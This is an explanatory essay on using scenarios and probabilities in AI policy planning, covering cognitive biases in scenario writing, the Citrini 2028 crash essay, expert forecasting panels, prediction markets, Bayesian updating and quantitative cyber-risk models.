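Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no difference. It seems an event can become more believable just by being easier to picture, even without a cause like the one Poland provided in the other experiment. The effect appeared in only one of the two football predictions.

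A scenario's writers spend far longer imagining it than its readers do. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that writers can overestimate the likelihood of a future they have described in detail, and that they can become more confident while still confused about parts of the story they glossed over. It recommends outside reviewers, and says that the project writes many scenarios with different starting conditions to avoid relying too much on one.

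Writing more scenarios can also inflate probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts considered detailed scenarios for questions such as whether Canada would break up. As they imagined more ways for each outcome to happen, they gave the outcomes higher probabilities, until these added up to more than 100%. Experts who liked to consider many points of view were more prone to this than experts who explained most things with one big idea.

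Suppose an official first gives the port a 90% chance of staying open and a 10% chance of closing. She then reads four stories and gives criminals a 6% chance of closing it, a hostile state 4%, a faulty update 7% and an angry employee 3%. If no two of these can happen together, the chance of closure is now 20%, which brings her total to 110%. She may have learned that closure was more likely than she thought, or the stories may have made her overestimate it. She has to decide which is true before she can correct her numbers to add up to 100%.

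The wording of a question can also prevent some errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In the original version, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the older men with heart attacks than for all men with heart attacks. The researchers then changed the question:

| Version of the question | Share making the error |
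|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many of the men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

A planner could use this approach by asking readers to imagine 100 possible versions of 2030. They would first estimate the number in which a gang gets into the terminals, then the number in which it gets in and closes the port. The students were answering a simple question about health, so the improvement may well be smaller for a complicated story about AI.

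### Evidence that scenarios can help

The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence, randomly assigned volunteers to a short course in scenario thinking, a short course in probability, or no training. It then scored their forecasts of real political and economic events. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues reported the results in 2014.

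The scenario course encouraged people to think of more possible outcomes, but also warned them against expecting too much change and assigning probabilities that total more than 100%. The probability course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Forecasts were more accurate with either course than with no training, and the probability course helped more.

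This is some evidence that scenario thinking can improve forecasts when forecasters also learn its common mistakes, but it doesn't show that reading *AI 2027* would make anyone a better forecaster. Most of the tournament's questions resolved within months, and many concerned events with close precedents, which favours people who look up past frequencies. A question about AI taking over most research has no such precedents, so the advantage of probability training may not carry over.

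Other experiments have looked at overconfidence, here meaning giving too narrow a range for an uncertain quantity. Paul Schoemaker, a specialist in decision-making, reported in 1993 that management students tended to give wider ranges after working with several scenarios. He suggested that planners can use one bias to offset another. People usually give unusual events too little weight, and stories make such events seem more likely than they are, so a few contrasting stories might make their estimates more accurate.

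Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning also reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains rather than losses. Like Schoemaker, they tested students, who have much less reason to resist a scenario in which a policy fails than a minister who has defended it for three years.

Together, these experiments support showing planners several contrasting scenarios and asking for probabilities separately. A single vivid story is riskier, although it can still help someone who has never considered the danger.

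### The Citrini essay

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published an essay, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38%. Companies have replaced software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI and spent the savings on more AI, which has led to more redundancies. Former high earners can no longer pay their mortgages. Software companies are defaulting on their debts because their customers can now have AI write the software they used to rent.

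Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *People are getting fake news on their phones* that Citrini's essay went viral over a weekend and seemingly set off a bout of market volatility. He notes that Citrini explicitly called it a scenario and not a firm prediction. Two days later, however, he wrote in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) that Citrini "predicts" a bloodbath in private credit.

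Citadel Securities, a large American trading firm, published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight. Lichtenberg summarises its main arguments, some of which address the scenario more directly than others. Flight points out that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. These figures are evidence against any claim that white-collar jobs were already collapsing in early 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about 2028.

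Flight's economic arguments are stronger because they challenge specific steps of the story. If companies automated office work very quickly, they would need far more computing power, and its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. The profits from automation would go to somebody, who would spend, invest or pay tax on them. Flight says total spending would collapse as Citrini describes only if workers lost their income and the owners of AI spent almost none of theirs.

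The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point, asking where AI companies' revenue would come from if so few people could afford to buy anything. In Citrini's defence, the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky mentioned the "Engels' pause", a period of British industrialisation when output per person rose while wages stagnated. That is a precedent for workers missing out on the gains, but not for a 38% crash.

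The essay's effect on the market is much harder to judge. It appeared before the volatility, and investors were talking about it, but Lichtenberg describes a market that was already nervous. New abilities in Anthropic's Claude models had helped cut about $2 trillion from the value of software companies in the preceding weeks, and another alarming essay about AI and office work was circulating. The S&P 500 was down by less than 2% over the month, so even if the essay had caused the whole fall, its effect on the index would have been small.

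A better test would compare companies that the essay named with similar companies that it didn't. If the named companies' shares fell further as soon as markets reopened, and no other news about them came out that weekend, the essay probably contributed. The test still wouldn't show whether investors believed the scenario, since some may have sold only because they expected others to. *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong thought that an expensive market was "looking for an excuse to fall". If he was right, another story might have had the same effect a week later.

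Even a real effect wouldn't mean that investors had mistaken a scenario for a forecast. Suppose that an investor had put the chance of Citrini's 38% crash at 1% and raised it to 3% after reading the essay. Her expected loss would rise by:

0.02 × 38% ≈ 0.8%

A fall of that size could therefore be a reasonable response to a small change of mind. But the experiments on imagination give some reason to doubt that the essay justified even that change.

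An influential enough scenario could also help cause the events it describes. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs estimated a 10% fall in share prices lasting through the second quarter of 2026 would take about half a percentage point off American economic growth that year. The actual fall was far smaller. Still, a finance ministry that plans to publish a scenario about a run on a particular bank should first consider whether publishing it could help cause the run.

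### Checks and what they catch

Most of these errors are hard to notice from inside a team, but several checks make them easier to find.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An independent team works from the same material | Choices that depend on who was in the room | Assumptions that both teams share |
| A named dissenter writes a note | Doubts that the group talked itself out of | Anything that no member doubted |
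| The team lists the scenarios it rejected | Gaps in the set and weak reasons for exclusions | Futures that nobody thought of |
| Someone writes a rival story in equal detail | Belief that comes from vividness | Errors common to both stories |
| The team discloses its funders and aims | A motive for preferring one ending | Sincere bias |

An independent team is the most expensive check, but it doesn't have to repeat the whole project. The ministry could give five outsiders its list of factors, ask them to choose five scenarios in a day, and compare the two sets. The outsiders should have different employers and advisers from the original team, or their agreement won't mean much. Where the two sets differ, the reasons are likely to be more useful than the number of scenarios in common.

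A dissenter is most useful when the disagreement is real. Research by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggests that a person who sincerely disagrees stimulates more original thinking than one assigned to argue the other side. The team can ask each member privately which scenario they find least convincing, then invite the person with the most serious objection to write a page for publication. If the page is signed, readers can follow up with the writer, though a junior official may reasonably prefer to stay anonymous.

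Keeping a list of rejected scenarios takes almost no effort while the team is working, but reconstructing one afterwards is very hard. Teams in a hurry tend to skip such records. *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios* (Crawford and Wright, 2022) reviewed 213 scenarios from the first wave of the pandemic and found that most of the reported processes fell towards the lower end of its quality standards. The Centre for Future Generations' published exclusions are a good model.

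The rival story should start from the same facts and reach a different ending by equally specific steps. A rival to the Citrini essay might be a memo from June 2028 in which AI has made services cheaper, the former software engineers have found other work, and unemployment is 4.5%. A one-paragraph summary of that future wouldn't be a fair comparison, since readers would find it harder to picture. Readers should give the two stories probabilities that total less than 100%, with the rest covering all other outcomes. Otherwise the second story may add to the inflation of probabilities that Tetlock found.

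Disclosure helps readers decide where to look for bias, but it doesn't show that anyone is wrong. An investor who has bet on falling share prices may still describe a crash accurately, and a trading firm may have good arguments against that description. A department that knows the UK team added a hopeful scenario for balance can still use that scenario, but shouldn't treat the mix of good and bad futures as evidence that they are equally likely.

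## Attaching probabilities to scenarios

Checking scenarios for bias doesn't show how likely each one is. The Government Office for Science did not estimate the likelihood of the five scenarios in its 2026 report. They overlap, since it expects the real future to combine elements of several or to move from one to another. The probabilities of overlapping scenarios don't have to add up to 100%, so it's unclear what a number for any one of them would mean. Also, officials who read that one scenario has a 60% chance may prepare only for that one, which defeats the purpose of writing five.

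The main argument for attaching probabilities is that readers supply their own anyway. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* that people who use climate scenarios without probabilities sometimes pick a few or assume that all are equally likely. A reader who weighted the five UK scenarios equally would give each 20%. Two describe slower AI progress, two describe continued progress and one describes a take-off, so those paths would get 40%, 40% and 20% only because of how many scenarios the Office wrote about each.

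Planners also need probabilities to set budgets. A policy that works in every scenario would remove this need, but Convergence Analysis thinks most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners must judge which scenarios are likelier. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) adds that policymakers need to tell a remote danger from a pressing one. Investors cannot do without probabilities, because an asset's price depends on its expected future income, which can't be calculated without them.

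### The argument over climate scenarios

Climate researchers had this dispute in 2001, after the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without saying which were likelier. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected in the *Nature* article *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that a response to global warming has to start with an assessment of how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, answered in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

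The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives the arguments for and against assigning probabilities to scenarios. Schneider and others in favor argue that if experts don't assign them, decision-makers will do it themselves, without experts' techniques for controlling bias. Opponents argue that researchers don't know, or can't agree on, how the climate and the economy interact, so an expert's percentage could suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

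The later history of the highest-emissions scenario supports both sides. In this fossil-intensive IPCC scenario, carbon dioxide roughly triples from its pre-industrial level to about 950 parts per million by 2100. Many studies used it, or its similar successor RCP8.5, as "business as usual", which readers naturally took to mean the expected outcome. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because coal use had stopped growing, contrary to the scenario's assumption, and clean energy had become much cheaper. The IPCC's 2021 report also described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

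Schneider could fairly say that a published probability might have prevented the mistake. But an expert estimating one in the late 2000s, when emissions were tracking the top of the IPCC's range, might well have rated the highest scenario quite likely. The case is therefore an argument for dating each probability and making someone responsible for revising it.

### When a probability makes sense

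Before assigning probabilities, planners need categories that don't overlap and that together cover every outcome. The easiest way to create them is to divide a measurable quantity into ranges. For example, a team could draw up a fixed list of 1,000 office tasks and count how many of them AI does better than a typical worker at the end of 2030. The categories could be fewer than 500, 500 to 949, and 950 or more.

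The five UK scenarios fail this test, but the Office also sorts them into three broad paths that nearly pass. In the first, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. In the second, it matches most people at most tasks, and in the third, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. These paths still leave a gap, because an AI that beats experts at two-thirds of tasks goes well beyond the second description but falls short of the third. A team that wanted to assign probabilities would have to define where one path ends and the next begins.

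A single story is a tiny part of its category. Suppose that the slow path has a 30% chance. The scenario called Slow Burn also specifies five other things, such as how widely people use AI and how well countries cooperate. If each of these has a 40% chance of turning out as described, given the ones before it, the chance of the whole scenario is:

0.3 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.3%

The five UK scenarios are detailed stories, so together they might cover only a few per cent of possible futures. Scaling their probabilities up to total 100% would therefore be a serious mistake. A planner can instead give the slow path a probability of 30% and use the Slow Burn scenario to illustrate it.

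Some experts are reluctant to give percentages, but a facilitator can instead ask them how many times more likely one range of progress is than another. If an expert judges the likelihoods of slow, moderate and rapid progress to be in the ratio 3:5:2, the corresponding probabilities are 30%, 50% and 20%.

### Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its monthly panel of AI experts and superforecasters about three such categories. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The moderate scenario lies in between. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel will, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

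FRI's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported the average expert's answers in late 2025 as a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of rapid progress, leaving about 49% for moderate progress. These figures are vote shares, which critics said FRI had misreported as probabilities, and FRI agreed to correct the description.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that the share of panelists who vote "rapid" differs from the chance that "rapid" wins the vote. Someone who is certain that 23% of panelists will vote "rapid" and most of the rest "moderate" would answer 23%, yet give "rapid" no chance of winning. Her answer also doesn't show how likely she thinks rapid progress is, since she may expect many panelists to misjudge the situation.

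Asking for the best match ensures that the categories cover every outcome, since a world in which AI falls far short of the slow description still counts as slow. But a single category can hide large differences between outcomes. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that the slow scenario already describes something close to AGI. A planner who worries about AI stagnating would need a fourth category.

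The shares also hide disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that across all the survey's questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's views have also shifted since then. Forecasting Research Institute surveys in summer 2025 and spring 2026 asked the same question about AI's importance in 2040, on a ten-level scale, and 264 experts and superforecasters took part in both. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This suggests the 2025 shares may now give rapid progress too little weight, though they came from a different question.

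### Forecasts that assume a scenario

The categories are more useful when experts also forecast what would happen in each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) collected such forecasts in May and June 2026. One question was about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Median expert forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
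|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

A planner can combine these with weights for the scenarios. Using 30%, 50% and 20% for slow, moderate and rapid progress, and writing *m* for the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if progress is moderate, the overall chance is:

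0.3 × 1% + 0.5 × *m* + 0.2 × 5% = 1.3% + 0.5*m*

If *m* is between the slow and rapid figures, the total is between 1.8% and 3.8%. So the moderate scenario, which gets the least attention, accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty in the total.

These forecasts don't show that speeding up AI would by itself raise the risk fivefold. A world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as a fiercer race between companies, and forecasters will have taken some of that into account. The same caution applies to the conditional forecasts in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), such as the chance that AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers by 2027.

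### Question clusters

Planners need evidence before 2030 about which category is right. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes a way to get it. A team derives several short-range questions from each scenario, has skilled forecasters answer them, and tracks whether the forecasts move towards one scenario and away from another. As questions resolve, the team revises its scenarios and writes new questions.

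Each question has to be so precise that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails because nobody can say exactly what counts as a threat or an interest. Scoblic and Tetlock apply their method to a RAND report with four scenarios for China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding". For the triumphant scenario, they ask whether China will control the Taiwan-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020; whether China's economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023; and when China's state television network will have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America.

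Precise questions should leave analysts less room to see what they want to see, and questions that could count against a scenario should help keep them from looking only for support. A varied set of questions should keep one unimportant event from determining how they judge the scenario. Forecasts can also warn of an event before it happens. If the estimated chance of China taking Taiwan rose from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know, even though this alone should barely affect anyone's view of China in 2050.

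Their examples show how hard it is to choose good questions. Taiwan still held Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and China's official growth rate for 2023 was about 5%. Neither result is much evidence about 2050. Growth above 10%, for example, was very unlikely even if China was on its way to dominance. The television question is flawed for a different reason. China's network could win the larger audience without becoming more popular, because the American government cut back Voice of America drastically in 2025. The answer to a useful question would probably differ between scenarios, and for the reason described in the scenario.

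Scoblic and Tetlock use short-range questions because, they say, even the best forecasters' accuracy is hard to distinguish from chance at three to five years. The evidence for that limit is weaker than it sounds. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), Tetlock's study of expert judgement found that accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but had no data showing that forecasts beyond three to five years were futile. Short-range questions are still better for this purpose because planners find out sooner whether the forecasters were right.

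### Trying it with a crowd

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tested a simplified version on a forecasting site called Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025, which differ in whether tension between the US and China rises and whether the AI industry booms. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance" both happen. In "Virtually Integrated" the industry booms while tension falls, and in "Domestic & Securitized" tension rises while the industry declines. CSET left out the fourth combination as unlikely, so the three scenarios don't cover every outcome.

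The researchers broke each scenario into trends that should come before it, then found statistics for each trend. For rising tension, they used trade, Chinese visas, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, who saw the past figures and predicted the next ones. CSET then measured how far the crowd expected each statistic to depart from its past trend:

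departure = (crowd forecast − projection from past data) / width of the projection's confidence interval

For trade in 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval's width of $156 billion gives a departure of about 0.9 toward rising tension. The other three measures scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and the average of all four was about 0.6. Together with a small expected rise in military AI spending, this suggested that Virtually Integrated was less likely than the other two scenarios, which were close in likelihood.

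CSET didn't calculate a total for each scenario because it thought it had too few measures and that a total would magnify errors in choosing and weighting them. One figure in its table could have made the totals misleading. Remote work was a sign of the Virtually Integrated scenario, and during the first year of the pandemic, the crowd's forecast for remote software jobs departed from the trend by 5.2. If CSET had simply added up the trends for and against each scenario, this figure would have put Virtually Integrated first, well ahead of the scenarios that the tension measures favoured.

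By 2025 the AI industry was booming and tension with China was high, so one of the crowd's two leading scenarios was broadly right. But the crowd was wrong about trade. According to the US Census Bureau, the 2021 total was over $650 billion, close to the $647 billion projection that the forecasters had rejected. A cluster of questions can point in the right direction even when some of the answers are poor, which is a good reason to ask many questions. The trade error is also a reason to compare a crowd's forecast with a simple trend before relying on it.

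The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, used the approach at a two-day workshop in 2023. They wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how quickly AI advanced, how many developers led the field, and whether companies and countries cooperated. Experts listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers turned the top twenty or so into questions, many of them about policies. In one comparison, on hardware policies, the median estimates of the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030 were 51% and 68%.

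That gap is hard to interpret because only about 20 people took part, and each question had five or six forecasters on average. With five forecasters, the median is the third-highest answer. If the answers are 30%, 45%, 51%, 70% and 80%, replacing the 30% answer with 75% moves the median from 51% to 70%. Metaculus says that the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience". The workshop is therefore better evidence that a small team can produce a list of relevant questions in two days than that hardware policies have a 17-point effect.

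One group's story also shows why planners should forecast the parts of a scenario separately. It was nearly right that OpenAI would release GPT-5 in mid-2025, but badly wrong that China would be at least five years behind the leading models.

Larger groups have a mixed record of forecasting AI. Convergence Analysis cites a finding that Metaculus forecasts narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, but also cites a more favourable review. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. This score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

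### Betting on the Citrini scenario

The prediction market Kalshi lets people bet on whether "the Citrini scenario" will happen, referring to the essay about an AI-driven crash. A market needs rules that settle every case, so Kalshi replaced the story with five economic conditions. As Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026) lists them, the market pays out if official releases before July 2028 show at least three of these:

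- unemployment above 10%;
- a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500 share index;
- a fall of more than 10% in a year in home values in major cities;
- workers receiving less than half of national income;
- consumer prices lower than a year earlier.

None of these criteria mentions AI. In the financial crisis of 2008–09, American share prices fell by more than 30%, house prices fell by more than 10% a year in many cities, and consumer prices fell below their level a year earlier. On a plain reading of the rules, that crisis would have counted as the Citrini scenario. If AI replaced millions of office workers but unemployment peaked at 9% and shares fell by 25%, the market could settle as "No", even though almost all of the essay's interesting claims would have been right.

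On 14 June 2026 the market price implied a 29% chance of a severe economic crisis from any cause, so the chance of the essay's version must be lower. Octagon AI, which sells market analysis, used its own model to estimate 18.9%, but that figure also covers the five conditions whatever their cause.

The price may also be inaccurate because the market was small, with open contracts worth only about $192,000 and less than $1,000 traded in the previous day. A large error should still attract money, since a trader who thought the true chance was 5% could buy a "No" contract for about 71 cents and expect to receive 95 cents on average.

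Kalshi could recover some of what it lost by adding a second market, which would apply only if the conditions are met, on whether AI caused the crisis. Someone, perhaps a panel of economists named in advance, would have to judge whether it did. A cluster could also include questions about earlier steps in the story, such as whether software companies default on their debts, which would be settled well before July 2028.

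### Updating on a signpost

A signpost is an observable sign that the world is moving towards one scenario and away from another. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a signpost should change each scenario's probability. Suppose a planner starts with 30% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid, close to the FRI panel's shares. The signpost is that by the end of 2027 a named independent evaluator reports that an AI system has completed, without help, at least half of a published set of software projects that each take a skilled person a month.

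Forecasters then estimate how likely this is in each scenario. They say 10% if progress is slow, 40% if it is moderate and 80% if it is rapid. These numbers are called likelihoods. If the signpost appears, the planner multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood and divides by the total:

| Scenario | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 8% |
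| Moderate | 50% | 40% | 0.20 | 51% |
| Rapid | 20% | 80% | 0.16 | 41% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.39 | 100% |

The probability of rapid progress has doubled and that of slow progress has fallen close to zero, but moderate progress is still the most likely. If the deadline passes without the signpost appearing, the same method gives 44% for slow progress, 49% for moderate and 7% for rapid.

The total of 0.39 means that the planner's own numbers imply a 39% chance of seeing the signpost. If forecasters asked directly to estimate this chance say 60%, either the starting probabilities or the likelihoods need another look.

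If the planner keeps the likelihoods and accepts that new evidence justifies the 60%, she can update before the deadline by mixing the two results. For rapid progress, that gives:

0.6 × 41% + 0.4 × 7% ≈ 27%

The probability of slow progress falls to about 22%, and that of moderate progress stays near 50%. A question cluster can shift a planner's probabilities in this way before any of its questions resolve. The calculation assumes that the new evidence affects the scenario probabilities only by changing the probability of the signpost.

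The likelihoods are guesses, and the result can be sensitive to them. With the same starting probabilities, other reasonable guesses would give:

| Likelihoods (slow, moderate, rapid) | Slow after | Moderate after | Rapid after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 60%, 80% | 6% | 61% | 33% |
| 5%, 20%, 80% | 5% | 36% | 58% |
| 30%, 40%, 50% | 23% | 51% | 26% |

In the second row, rapid progress becomes the most likely scenario only because the forecasters thought the signpost was harder to reach in the other two. In the third row, they thought it could easily appear in any scenario, so seeing it barely changes the probabilities. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so halving all three leaves the result the same. Forecasters can therefore concentrate on how much more likely the signpost is in one scenario than in another.

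People who start with very different probabilities will also end up with very different ones. With the original likelihoods, a sceptic who gives rapid progress 5%, moderate 35% and slow 60% ends up at about 17% for rapid progress. Someone who starts at 50% for rapid, 40% for moderate and 10% for slow ends up at 70%. Planners should run the calculation for both starting points before they average the probabilities.

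The most tempting error is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a second evaluator soon reports the same result. Treating it as a new signpost with the original likelihoods would raise the probability of rapid progress from 41% to 61%. But if both evaluators tested the same AI system on similar projects, the second report adds very little, so the probability should stay near 41%. Evidence from another part of the economy, such as how many companies let AI run such projects unsupervised, would be more informative.

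Before a signpost's deadline, forecasters should write down how likely it is to appear under each scenario. Once the signpost has appeared, anyone who favours the rapid-progress scenario will find it easy to believe that only rapid progress could have produced it.

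## Turning a harm scenario into a loss estimate

To decide how much to spend on preventing fraud, a bank needs a harm scenario with a number for each step, not just the chance of rapid AI progress. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call this combination of scenario building and estimation "risk modelling". They argue that numbers give an incomplete picture of the risk without scenarios, and that people need the numbers to weigh a risk against costs and benefits.

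### From a story to a yearly loss

Imagine a payments company that sees 40 serious attempts at theft a year. In each one, criminals trick an employee into giving away her login, use it to reach the payment system without setting off an alarm, and move the money before anyone can stop them. The company estimates the chance of each step, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step | Without AI | With AI help |
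|---|---|---|
| Get an employee's login | 16% | 20% |
| Reach the payment system unnoticed | 25% | 30% |
| Move the money in time | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attempt | 2% | 3% |

AI helps the criminals write a convincing message and find their way around an unfamiliar network, but it doesn't make the transfer any faster. If each successful theft costs $50 million, the expected yearly losses are:

Without AI: 40 × 2% × $50 million = $40 million

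With AI: 40 × 3% × $50 million = $60 million

In this simple version, no actual year costs $40 million, because losses come in lumps of $50 million. If thefts happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare events. The average, λ, is 0.8 thefts a year without AI and 1.2 with it. The chance of at least one theft is:

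1 − e^(−λ)

This gives 55% without AI and 70% with it. The same distribution gives the chance of worse years:

| Thefts in a year | Loss | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 45% | 30% |
| 1 | $50 million | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | $100 million | 14% | 22% |
| 3 or more | At least $150 million | 5% | 12% |

The expected loss rises by half, but a loss of at least $150 million becomes more than twice as likely. A company that could survive two thefts in a year but not three should pay more attention to the second figure.

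### Which estimate matters most

The company doesn't really know any of these numbers exactly. Suppose that it is 90% confident in each of the ranges below for attacks with AI help. Changing one estimate at a time, while keeping the others at their best guesses, shows how much each one matters:

| Estimate | Range | Expected yearly loss | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 to 80 | $30–120 million | 45–91% |
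| Success rate | 2% to 4.5% | $40–90 million | 55–83% |
| Loss per theft | $10–250 million | $12–300 million | 70% |

Uncertainty about the loss per theft widens the range of expected loss the most, but it doesn't affect the chance of a theft, which depends most on the number of attempts. An analyst therefore has to decide which result she cares about before looking for the estimate that affects it most.

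Modellers use Monte Carlo simulation to vary all three estimates at once. A computer picks a random value for each estimate, favouring more likely values, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times. If the company uses lognormal distributions, which treat being too high or too low by the same factor as equally likely, the middle 90% of results run from about $10 million to $360 million. The median is still $60 million, but the mean is about $109 million because a few very expensive thefts pull it up. Multiplying the three best guesses would therefore have understated the expected loss by almost half.

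Comparing the ranges also helps decide what to research. Learning the exact success rate would narrow the overall range only slightly, to about $10–350 million. If the finance department could narrow the loss per theft to $25–100 million, the overall range would shrink to about $21–173 million. An AI developer who only wants to know by what proportion its model raises the loss can ignore the loss per theft, because it cancels out. The success rates with and without AI matter most for that calculation.

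### The six steps of a real model

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a six-step method for building such models for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps, and a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

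1. **Choose the scenarios.** The modellers combined types of attacker, target and attack, which can give 560 combinations. With help from four cybersecurity experts, they chose nine, based on past attacks, plausibility and where AI seemed likely to help.
2. **Break each scenario into quantities.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Counting attackers and attempts separately matters because AI could attract new criminals or speed up existing ones. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers try to do and how.
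3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The sources are threat intelligence, past cases and expert review.
4. **Choose a measure of AI ability.** After considering more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, the modellers chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid people to find.
5. **Estimate what AI adds.** Experts say how likely a given attacker would be to complete a step with an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. An analyst can then take a new AI model's benchmark score and read off an estimate for each step.
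6. **Combine the estimates.** The modellers put them into a Bayesian network, a diagram of events with arrows showing which affect which, and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run takes all its values from a single expert, so one expert's view of the damage never gets mixed with another's view of the chance of success.

The second step, dividing the story into parts, is partly a matter of taste. Touzet and colleagues describe the two standard tools. A fault tree starts from the loss and works backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it, while an event tree starts from one event and follows its possible consequences. Neither tool determines how finely to divide the story. Experts find narrow questions easier, and many small steps show more precisely where a defence would help. But if modellers divide "getting into the network" into particular techniques, they may forget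 one that an expert answering the broader question might have considered. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues keep dividing until an expert can estimate each step. They leave out anything the attack could succeed without, and avoid listing the same cause of failure twice.

They also tested the review in the third step by changing three of the 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for those three, before sending them to one reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and a planted error is easier to spot than a mistake in an honest estimate.

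The fifth step takes the most work. Experts may need up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, so nine people did this for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the modellers had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds, such as someone who tests companies' defences by attacking them. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

### What the cyber models found

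In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems at the time than without AI. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. Neither beginners nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. AI increased both the number of attacks and their quality, and none of the four quantities was mainly responsible for the increase in risk. Among the 14 objectives in the MITRE catalogue, AI helped most with gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though the size of the benefit varied widely.

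The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts and the amount of damage, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas the damage from an attack has no obvious limit. The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI, for which a regulator would most want reliable estimates.

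The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the human experts', but often predicted much smaller increases in attacks and damage. Their answers also expressed less uncertainty, especially about very capable AI. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the estimates for scenarios that only the language model assessed probably understate the risk, and their ranges are too narrow.

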